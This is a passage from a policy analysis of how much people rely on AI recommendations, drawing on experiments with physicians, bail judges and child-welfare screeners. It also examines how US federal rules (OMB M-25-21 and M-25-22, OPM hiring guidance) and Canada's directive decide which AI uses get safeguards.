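Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the draft guidelines, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, the original starting date, only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products they designed before the rules existed. It also gives a private lender with an old credit model a reason not to improve it, because a significant redesign would trigger all the duties at once.

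## Measuring whether people follow the AI output

California's test of the human reviewer and the FDA's exemption for software that advises doctors both assume that people who can judge a case independently will do so. Some recent experiments have tested that assumption by giving professionals deliberately wrong advice.

In a trial that ran from June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given the errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for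 the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were also less accurate, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations were unaltered. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice diagnoses in those cases were about 29 points less accurate. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, although doing so was optional.

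The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but some of it may come from good advice helping the other group. The trial had no group without AI, and physicians working alone might have scored close to either figure. To measure how far the advice changed the physicians' decisions, the researchers would have needed to know what the physicians would have decided without it.

### Why the override rate misleads

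An organisation may cite its override rate, the share of AI recommendations that its staff reject, to show that they use their own judgement. If a lender's software recommends refusal in 200 cases and the officers refuse 190, the override rate is 5%, which looks like almost complete deference to the software.

An override rate of 5% is consistent with either a small or a large effect of the software on refusals. If most of the 200 applicants were plainly poor risks, the officers might have refused 170 of them without seeing any AI output. The software then added a net 20 refusals, or 10 percentage points. If the officers would have refused only 60, it added a net 130, or 65 points.

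Reliance is the difference in decisions with and without the AI output. For a recommendation to refuse, it is:

*share of these applicants refused when officers see the output − share refused when they don't*

The 20 extra refusals are a net figure. The officers could have refused 25 people they would otherwise have approved, and approved five they would otherwise have refused. The figure also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. If the model was right about the 130 extra applicants, heavy reliance on it saved the lender money.

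Automation bias is harder to establish than reliance because it means relying on the output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is hard to prove when nobody can identify the correct, unbiased decision. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty falls on providers, although many of the causes lie in the organisation that uses the system.

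### Withholding the output at random

The most direct way to estimate reliance is to let the software produce an output for every case and show staff only a random selection. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores arrested people on their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula turns the scores and some local considerations into a recommendation for either cash bail or release without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give interim counts for 1,891 cases, which produce these figures:

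| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% | 8.3 points |
| Cash bail across all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | 0.4 points |

The judge's decisions differed from about a quarter of the recommendations the judge saw and from 30% of those the judge did not see. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from scrutinising the tool, and the rejection rate alone is poor evidence of independence. Seeing the recommendations increased agreement by an estimated 5.6 points, a modest and uncertain effect with a plausible range of about 2 to 10.

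Cash bail, in the bottom row, was almost equally common in both groups because the tool led the judge to impose it on some people and spare others. A lender that compared only its total refusals before and after installing a model could miss reliance for the same reason. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial's preliminary data, tentatively suggested such opposing shifts, with more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky.

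Randomly withholding the output can also show whether it makes decisions more accurate. Nobody learns how a person who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, but randomization makes the share of people who would have behaved well about the same in the groups with and without the output. That unknown share therefore cancels out when researchers compare the groups' error rates. In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

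Randomly showing or hiding an AI output is easiest to justify while it is unclear whether the output helps. Once a hospital has good evidence that an alert saves lives, hiding it from some doctors would risk patients' lives for a better measurement. Showing a doubtful score can also harm the people it wrongly marks as risky. A lender would need only around 150 recommendations shown and 150 hidden to detect a rise in refusals from 85% to 95%.

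A more serious difficulty is that people remember what the software told them about earlier cases. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the total effect into the immediate effect of seeing an output for the first time and the habituation effect of having seen many.

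Suppose loan officers who have never used the model refuse 85% of a certain kind of applicant. They refuse 90% when they first see its recommendations and 97% after a year, so the immediate effect is 5 points, habituation adds 7, and the total is 12. But by then they have learned that the model tends to recommend refusing applicants with irregular incomes, and they refuse 92% even when the lender hides the model's output. If the lender used a lottery at that stage to decide when to show the output, it would measure an effect of only 5 points (97% minus 92%), because the model has already changed how the officers judge cases without it.

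Wang and Baiocchi would instead randomise the decision-makers. Some would always see the output, some never would, and others would start or stop seeing it at different times. This needs many more staff than a single branch has, and a lender may not want half its officers to work without a tool it has paid for. The Dane County researchers looked for carry-over between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

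Software can also permanently withhold advice that it predicts will not help, an idea that *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) explores. This could improve decisions, but it would not measure reliance, because the cases with advice would already differ from those without it.

### Asking for a view first

A cheaper method is to have staff record a decision, show them the output and let them revise their decision. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries this way. For each of 16 questions, the physicians answered alone, saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

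Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. Across 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Measuring these two cases separately is useful because an override rate combines rejections of good advice with rejections of bad advice.

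The study had no group that simply reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement. Recording a view first can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A person who has already entered "approve" may defend that answer, even though she might have accepted the AI's recommendation to refuse if she had seen it first. In everyday work, people who know that the AI's answer comes next could enter their first view with little thought. The method also takes time, and a lender may have bought the software to save time.

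### Learning from known errors

Organisations can also check how staff respond when an output is known to be wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) did this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate, with help from a tool that scores families from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

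Workers spotted many families whose risk the tool had understated. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing overstated risk, except among the highest scores. The tool marked some calls for mandatory investigation, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all marked calls and 57% of those marked by mistake.

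The workers did respond to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory mark, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery, although the researchers found no other change at the time that would explain the increase.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that nobody could ethically plant such errors in real reports of child abuse. Studying accidental errors avoids that problem, but an organisation has to keep the outputs its staff saw, discover the fault and let outsiders study it. Planting errors in invented or closed cases is safer, as in the Pakistani trial. But staff may behave differently when no real person is at risk, and the errors are usually far more frequent than in a working system. Users may soon stop trusting an AI that is wrong half the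 time, but may miss a rare error because they have stopped checking.

### Five conditions for independent judgment

A human decision justifies lighter review of the AI only if the person has the time, information, competence and authority to disagree with it, and does not expect to be penalized for disagreeing. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

Time pressure probably contributes to over-reliance. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research linking the two, and the FDA's guidance makes the same connection. But more time is not enough to prevent over-reliance, since the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did much worse with flawed advice. Using advice well may also take longer than working without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed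 more time.

The source of information seems to matter more than the amount. The hotline workers could look at the county's records themselves, and these were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The dermatology physicians saw sources that the AI had selected. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of its citations supported its answer, and in 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

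These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The result still raises doubts about the FDA's exemption, which depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

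Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a working AI system and were wrong unusually often, so the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital.

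The hotline workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, an advantage that future staff may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who trained with the tool's scores would notice its mistakes as often.

The Allegheny workers overrode a third of the mandatory marks even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Formal permission may matter less than what people think their employer wants. When researchers interviewed 13 professionals after a hiring and lending experiment, the participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

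#### Blame for disagreeing

Judges in Kentucky provide the best evidence on penalties. Before June 2011, they could already see a risk score when setting bail. That month, the state began requiring them to consider the scores and added a recommendation against money bail for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that judges changed their practice but drifted back towards their old habits over time, so measuring only the first few months would have overstated the lasting effect.

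In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, whose calculation had not changed. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that increase could have come from judges starting to use scores they had previously ignored, but Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20% or so, the recommendation itself made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

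Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges shift some of the blame. If a judge releases someone who is then rearrested, the judge can point to the official policy that recommended release. The evidence fits this account, though it doesn't directly show what judges feared. It also suggests that the form of an AI judgment can affect people even when its content stays the same. A lender that adds "recommend decline" to a 12% estimate may get more refusals from the same officers, partly because officers won't be blamed for loans the bank didn't make.

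People who want to avoid blame for a decision can also make their reliance on an AI output look greater than it is. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who selectively cited risk scores to justify harsh pretrial decisions. Some of them might have made the same decisions without the scores. An officer's note that "the model rated this applicant as high risk" is therefore poor evidence that the model changed the outcome.

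### When people ignore good advice, and when they improve on it

Besides over-relying on AI output, people can make worse predictions by departing from it. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published experiments in which laypeople predicted defendants' behaviour using a risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise such early findings as showing that people with a score may predict better than people without one, but still do worse than the score alone and may use it in ways that widen racial disparities.

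Physicians have also left good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial that found clearer benefits, whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but physicians working with the AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

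The hiring and lending experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had an AI that favoured men and Germans. Participants earned more if the people they chose performed well in a task or repaid more money.

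Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Yet the discriminatory AI still shifted their choices towards men, whereas participants without AI had tended to favour women. Someone looking only at how often participants overrode the AI would have missed this effect. Warning participants that the AI might lead them to discriminate did not prevent it.

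Research on courts has generally found weaker effects than the experiment with radiologists. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One possible reason, suggested by De-Arteaga and colleagues, is that people often distrust software that predicts human behaviour, whereas much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a correct answer to find. If so, a loan officer with a default estimate may behave more like a bail judge than a radiologist, and lawmakers should be wary of applying figures from one field to another.

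Some overrides improve on the AI. When the hotline workers investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated and to 15% of the others. In Dane County, following the tool's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions for some outcomes, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

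By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, another study of bail, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Encouraging every judge to override more often would therefore probably make a court's decisions worse, unless the court could work out what the successful judges were doing differently.

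## Government use and purchasing: classification, bundled products and pilots

US federal agencies rarely have evidence about reliance like that which researchers collected in Dane County and Allegheny County. They still have to decide how much influence each of their AI systems has, because OMB's safeguards apply only when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Each agency classifies its own systems, and a system classified as not meeting this test is exempt from all the safeguards.

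### The "principal basis" test

OMB's 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 2024 memorandum already used the phrase "a principal basis" in its definitions, and it used "control or significantly influence" to introduce its lists of uses that agencies had to presume were covered. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by Valerie Wirtschafter, overstates the change by describing the old rules as covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes and the new ones as covering AI that is the principal basis for them.

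The change to those lists still matters. Under the 2024 list, software that significantly influenced federal loan decisions counted as covered until a senior official showed that it was not a principal basis for them. The 2025 list includes only uses in which AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official now seems to have to decide whether that is true before the presumption applies, even though the presumption should help settle that question. An official who thinks the software only informs loan officers could conclude that the presumption never applied and that there was nothing to document.

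The research institute Data & Society (2023) had urged OMB to keep the list wider than systems that directly control outcomes. The main differences between the two memorandums are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision | The same |
| When a listed use is presumed to be covered | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
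| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the agency's Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", in writing |
| Telling OMB about a rebuttal | Within 30 days | On request |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision, and a way to opt out | Generally required | Not required |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under certain conditions |

The 2025 list is still long and includes applications for federal loans and benefits, medical diagnosis, risk assessments in policing and immigration, federal hiring, and translation when the answers are legally binding. It also includes detecting benefit fraud, which Colorado's law may leave out. OMB dropped some uses that were on the 2024 lists, such as setting interest rates, maintaining voting systems and detecting cheating by students. A dropped use can still meet the definition of high-impact AI, but the agency no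 longer assumes from the start that it does.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) find more continuity than change between the 2024 memorandum and its replacement, which they consider surprising given the politics. Both require agencies to stop using AI that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards. Friedler and Selbst see the removal of notice and opt-out as a move away from individual rights and towards managing the risks of whole systems. Friedler worked on the 2024 memorandum, so is not a neutral judge of its replacement, but the deletions are plain from the texts.

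People who aren't told that software was used in a decision still have the right to appeal, but that right is harder to use. A loan applicant who doesn't know that software estimated her risk at 12% can appeal the refusal, but she has no reason to ask whether the software was wrong.

### Why a rebuttal is easier than a waiver

The appendix to the 2025 memorandum, available from the ACLU (2025), sets out the safeguards. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. A named person must sign to accept the risk.

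Each agency must appoint a Chief AI Officer, who may waive a particular safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that it is still valid.

The agency can also decide that the system isn't high-impact. For a listed use, a less senior official can make this rebuttal by writing to the Chief AI Officer, who may disagree and restore the classification. OMB sees the document only if it asks for it. Rebuttal is easier than getting a waiver, and if it succeeds it removes all the safeguards, while a waiver removes only the ones it names.

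The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of every such determination and its justification. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) explains how and when to publish waivers and gives no matching instructions for determinations. When an agency rebuts the presumption, the public inventories may therefore show little more than a menu selection.

There is a reasonable case for letting agencies decide. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB's small technical office could not oversee thousands of systems, and that medical staff at a health agency understand a diagnostic tool better than OMB does. A lower-ranking official may also know more than the Chief AI Officer about how colleagues use the software. But that official may also be responsible for getting the software into service, and would then be deciding whether to delay their own project.

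### What the federal inventories show

Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before.

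Wirtschafter compared the uses that agencies flagged under each memorandum. In 2024, agencies classed 351 uses, or 16.5% of the inventory, as affecting rights or safety. In 2025, they classed 445 uses as high-impact, about a quarter more, but these made up a smaller share of the inventory (12.3%).

Part of the fall in the share of high-impact uses comes from a change in what NASA reports, which has little to do with how agencies treat risky systems. NASA reported 425 AI uses in 2025, up from 18, because it had started to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only one of them is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

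To follow individual systems, Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept that status and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the status, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

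These matches cover only about 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. Agencies may have renamed, retired or removed the other 144 or so, and nobody can tell from the published data how many would now count as high-impact. A permanent ID number for each use would solve most of this problem, but some agencies don't publish one, and OMB allows them to delete the ID column from their public inventories.

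#### Arbitrage or honest reclassification

The downgrades would be regulatory arbitrage if agencies changed only the label while the software and its effects stayed the same. Some evidence suggests this happened. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into compliance or stop using them, and FedScoop reports that several changed their inventories around that date, in some cases by removing the high-impact label. The consolidated inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, about one for every four high-impact uses.

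The same facts are consistent with an honest correction. Agencies had to flag many uses in 2024 because the AI significantly influenced a decision, even if it was not a principal basis for one. An official who later applied the definition carefully could properly remove some of them. One would also expect officials to look closely at hurried classifications when a compliance deadline arrived. An agency that had given its staff more time and information in the meantime might actually have reduced the software's influence.

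To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would need to know whether the work changed between the two inventories and what staff decided with and without the AI output. The inventories don't include either. Wholesale relabelling is unlikely because 85% kept their status, but that figure gives little indication of why the other 32 changed.

Agencies may also have had less incentive to relabel than it seems. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. If an agency can keep the high-impact label and leave the form incomplete, it gains less from removing the label. However, the figure may overstate how many uses lacked the safeguards themselves. Wirtschafter counted "in process" as missing for systems already in use, and agencies first published these inventories in January, more than two months before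 the safeguards were due. An agency may also have tested a system without reporting it. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards in more detail in 2024, and that the loss of that detail made her less confident that the department was being careful, although the safeguards themselves might not have changed.

#### Threat reports and prisoners' risk scores

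One of the downgraded uses is sorting threat reports at FBI field offices. Suppose the software ranks 1,000 reports and agents have time to read 300. The agents decide which of those 300 to pursue, so the ranking is arguably not a principal basis for any investigation they open. But it is almost the whole reason that nobody reads the other 700. If one of those describes a real attack, the important decision was to leave it unread, and no agent knew about that decision.

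Both the 2024 and the 2025 memorandums mention a similar risk, from an AI application that "silently declines to take an action". FBI agents might eventually read every report, in which case the ranking affects only the order in which they read them. Whether the downgrade was reasonable depends on what happens to the reports at the bottom of the list.

Another Justice Department tool, PATTERN, predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions about early release. Two offices in the department listed what appears to be the same use, but only one classified it as high-impact. This is weak evidence of arbitrage, because an agency trying to avoid the safeguards would presumably not leave the stricter label in its inventory. But it shows that a prisoner's protection may depend on which office classifies the tool.

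Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security also applied the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed uses presumed to be high-impact as not high-impact whenever the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. The Federation of American Scientists warns of fragmented governance and uneven protection for the people AI affects most.

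Inconsistent wording may contribute to the confusion. The memorandum's definition requires AI to be "a" principal basis for a decision, so a decision can have several. Brookings quotes the test as "the principal basis", and a footnote in OMB's purchasing memorandum of the same day uses "the primary basis". If a loan officer gives equal weight to a risk estimate and an applicant's income, both could be principal bases, but neither is the primary one.

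Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler proposed asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which she considers much easier to determine. That standard would cover the FBI's ranking regardless of how much weight it carries. It would also cover a program that converts scanned loan applications into text, so an agency might spend months testing software whose mistakes anyone could see.

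### Federal hiring: when review by an official is enough

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, tried to make the test more precise in August 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". Agencies should ask what actually justified a decision, even when an official has approved it.

OPM presumes that résumé-screening software is high-impact, a reading that avoids the circularity in OMB's list. It says the output is typically not a principal basis for a decision if the software finds and summarises the relevant documents and an official checks the originals before deciding. But if officials in practice ratify the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The same applies to a rejection if the official's recorded reason merely repeats the software's.

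An official must also be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If nobody can, OPM thinks the score is probably a principal basis even if a person certifies it. A language model that gave an applicant 71 out of 100 without a usable breakdown would therefore need the safeguards.

This is a better test than counting clicks, and it gives agencies a reason to buy software whose results people can check, but it is hard to verify from outside. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and an official needs 12 minutes to read each application, or 80 hours in total. With software that highlights the relevant passages, she spends three minutes on each and finishes in 20 hours. She may have read the important parts faster, or she may have stopped reading and simply agreed with the software. In either case, the file would contain her name, her reasons and references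 to the application.

OPM requires some accuracy checks on samples of applications, with particular attention to applicants whom the process would remove from consideration. If some officials assessed the sampled applications without seeing the AI output, the checks would also measure how much officials rely on that output.

OPM isn't a neutral interpreter, because it wants agencies to hire within 80 days on average and warns that they may be losing efficiency by not adopting AI. It supplies model wording for agencies that want to rebut the presumption, with a space for facts about their workflow. Standard wording can help an honest official produce a complete record, but it also makes it easier to write one that sounds complete when it isn't. OPM also supplies wording for the opposite conclusion. Even after a rebuttal, agencies must check that the software applies veterans' preference correctly,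 keep an auditable record and let rejected applicants seek reconsideration.

### Common commercial products

Most AI in use at federal agencies comes at least partly from contractors. Brookings puts the share at 72% of deployed uses for which agencies reported the developer. Purchase terms therefore often determine whether an agency can examine a system at all.

Under OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, an agency buying an AI system must test the proposed product as far as practicable before choosing it. The contract must let the agency keep monitoring the system. The agency must use its own data for any independent evaluation, and the supplier should not have access to these data because it could tune the product to pass. For high-impact uses, the contract must also ensure compliance with the safeguards in M-25-21.

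None of this applies to a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. Agencies decide whether a product qualifies by considering whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. A standard word processor that corrects grammar qualifies, but according to OMB, one that people use mainly for its AI probably doesn't. The Department of the Interior (2026) repeats the exclusion in its own purchasing policy.

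The exclusion makes sense for spellcheckers, because a supplier with millions of customers won't renegotiate its contract for each agency, and a spelling mistake rarely causes anyone to lose a benefit. But the test is mainly about the product, even though the risk depends on what staff use it for. Suppose an agency buys an ordinary office suite with an AI assistant, and staff start asking the assistant to rank 200 grant applications. The suite still has substantial purposes apart from AI, so the purchase probably remains outside M-25-22.

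M-25-21 would still apply to the ranking, because it covers what the AI does, regardless of how the agency obtained it. If the ranking is a principal basis for awarding grants, the agency must give applicants all the safeguards. But it may have bought the suite without any right to see the supplier's test results or technical documents. The agency could still submit invented applications and examine the rankings, which the memorandum allows when the supplier withholds its code and data. It could learn this way that the assistant favours long applications, but it might not learn why, or whether next month's version will do the same.

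#### Lighter reporting and its exception

OMB similarly lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively in the inventories, so one entry can cover many offices. These uses include transcribing meetings, sorting incoming email, drafting documents, searching agency information and summarising long reports. An agency must still list any high-impact use separately.

The lighter reporting is proportionate for most of these uses. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If each employee used it for ten tasks and every task needed its own entry, one agency would have 100,000 entries to write, and the few that mattered would be nearly impossible to find.

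But some of the categories are defined by what the AI produces, regardless of how people use it. "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" could mean summarising a conference or a disabled person's medical file. If the summary of the medical file leaves out a diagnosis, an official may refuse the person's claim. The exception for high-impact uses should cover that case, but only if somebody first recognises the summary as a principal basis for the refusal. An official who thinks of the software as a reading aid is unlikely to consider whether it was, and the collective entry gives outsiders no reason to ask.

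Purchasing policy is also moving towards commercial products. A 2026 OMB memorandum increases scrutiny of agencies that choose customised contracts, according to *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* on the market-analysis site GovWin IQ. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had to tell OMB about their recent non-commercial contracts by 4 May. The policy is not meant to avoid AI review, and commercial software may well be cheaper and better tested. M-25-22 also still covers products that are mainly AI, such as a chatbot subscription. But an agency that replaces a specialised case-management system with a general office product containing similar AI could move from the stricter purchasing rules to none, while satisfying a separate instruction to buy commercially.

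### New features, free trials and small purchases

An agency can acquire AI without deciding to buy it when a supplier adds a summarising tool or a risk score to software the agency already uses. OMB tells agencies to consider, where relevant, requiring suppliers to announce new AI features before adding them. It also says agencies should make sure before a feature is released that it will comply with M-25-21, which is difficult if the contract doesn't require the supplier to give notice.

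M-25-22 closes part of this gap because it applies to an older contract when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend it after 30 September 2025. A contract with annual options would therefore have come under the rules within about a year. Renewal gives the agency a chance to ask what the supplier has added, but the new feature may have influenced thousands of cases by then.

The government also supplies software this way. OPM says it will keep adding AI features to the tools that agencies use to advertise jobs, assess applicants and manage staff. A human resources office might gain a candidate-matching function without signing a new agreement.

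Free trials and small purchases are another possible gap. M-25-22 has no special rule for either. It applies to contracts that follow a "solicitation", a formal request for offers, and a manager who accepts a supplier's online terms for a three-month trial hasn't issued one. Officials can also make very small purchases with a government payment card without seeking competing quotes. A monthly subscription to an AI tool may cost little even if the tool affects thousands of people, so the price is a poor guide to how much review the tool needs.

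As with bundled products, the duties in M-25-21 would still apply to a high-impact use, but the agency skips the step at which specialists would have noticed it. For an ordinary AI purchase, M-25-22 requires a team that would typically include experts in privacy, security, civil rights and law. A free trial may involve only the employee who wants to try the tool.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. The most relevant evidence comes from American cities, which OMB's memorandums do not bind. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of seven cities and found that AI often bypassed conventional procurement. Interviews with 18 people can show that these routes exist and why they worry oversight staff, but not what share of AI arrives through them. The problem may also be less common in federal agencies,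 because they have larger legal and technical staffs than most cities.

Government employees probably use these channels more often for convenience than to avoid scrutiny. A city employee with a backlog of complaints may try a free tool because buying one would take nine months. The motive makes little difference to a resident whose complaint the tool marks as unimportant.

### Pilots

Under M-25-21, pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency must centrally track the certification and apply the safeguards where practicable. When possible, it must also give people who may interact with the AI enough notice to choose whether to take part. In 2024 OMB encouraged pilots as the final stage of testing, with strong monitoring, but did not exempt them from the safeguards.

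As a result, a person may be more likely to learn that AI is being used during a pilot than after full deployment, for which OMB no longer requires notice or a way to opt out. But the pilot condition covers only people who "may interact with the AI". A loan officer who reads the 12% estimate clearly interacts with it, but the applicant it describes may never do so.

Agencies need some freedom to run pilots. A model that works well on old files may fail when officers use it under pressure, and agencies can only find that out by letting officers use it. A pilot is also a good time to measure how much officers rely on the output, by withholding it at random. Full documentation before a two-week trial with 50 volunteers would take more work than it was worth.

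OMB sets no maximum length or size for a pilot. Suppose a federal loan programme tries the 12% model in one region for a year and refuses 1,500 people with its help. Each refusal has the same consequences as it would after full deployment. A year in one region is arguably "limited", and a second year in a different region perhaps is too. The Chief AI Officer's certification is a real check, but the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish it.

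Agencies' inventories include pilots, but OMB requires information about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the uses with a known status are in pilots or at an earlier stage. Many of these affect nobody yet, and the figure doesn't show how many pilots involve important decisions or how long they have run. An agency could address the main concern by publishing each pilot's end date and the number of people whose cases it may affect.

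### Canada's wider rule

Canada's federal government sets a lower threshold. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so a department can't avoid the directive by arguing that an official gave the output limited weight. An estimate of 12% that helped an official decide on a federal loan would be covered whether it was the main reason for the decision or one of twenty.

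The directive varies a department's duties to keep the burden proportionate. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. The level depends on, among other things, how serious the effects on people could be and how easily the department could reverse them. Duties such as peer review and human involvement become stricter at higher levels. The cutoffs are much less sharp than under the American rule, because a department that understates a system's importance moves it down a level but doesn't escape every duty. The department can still lighten its duties by answering the questions optimistically.

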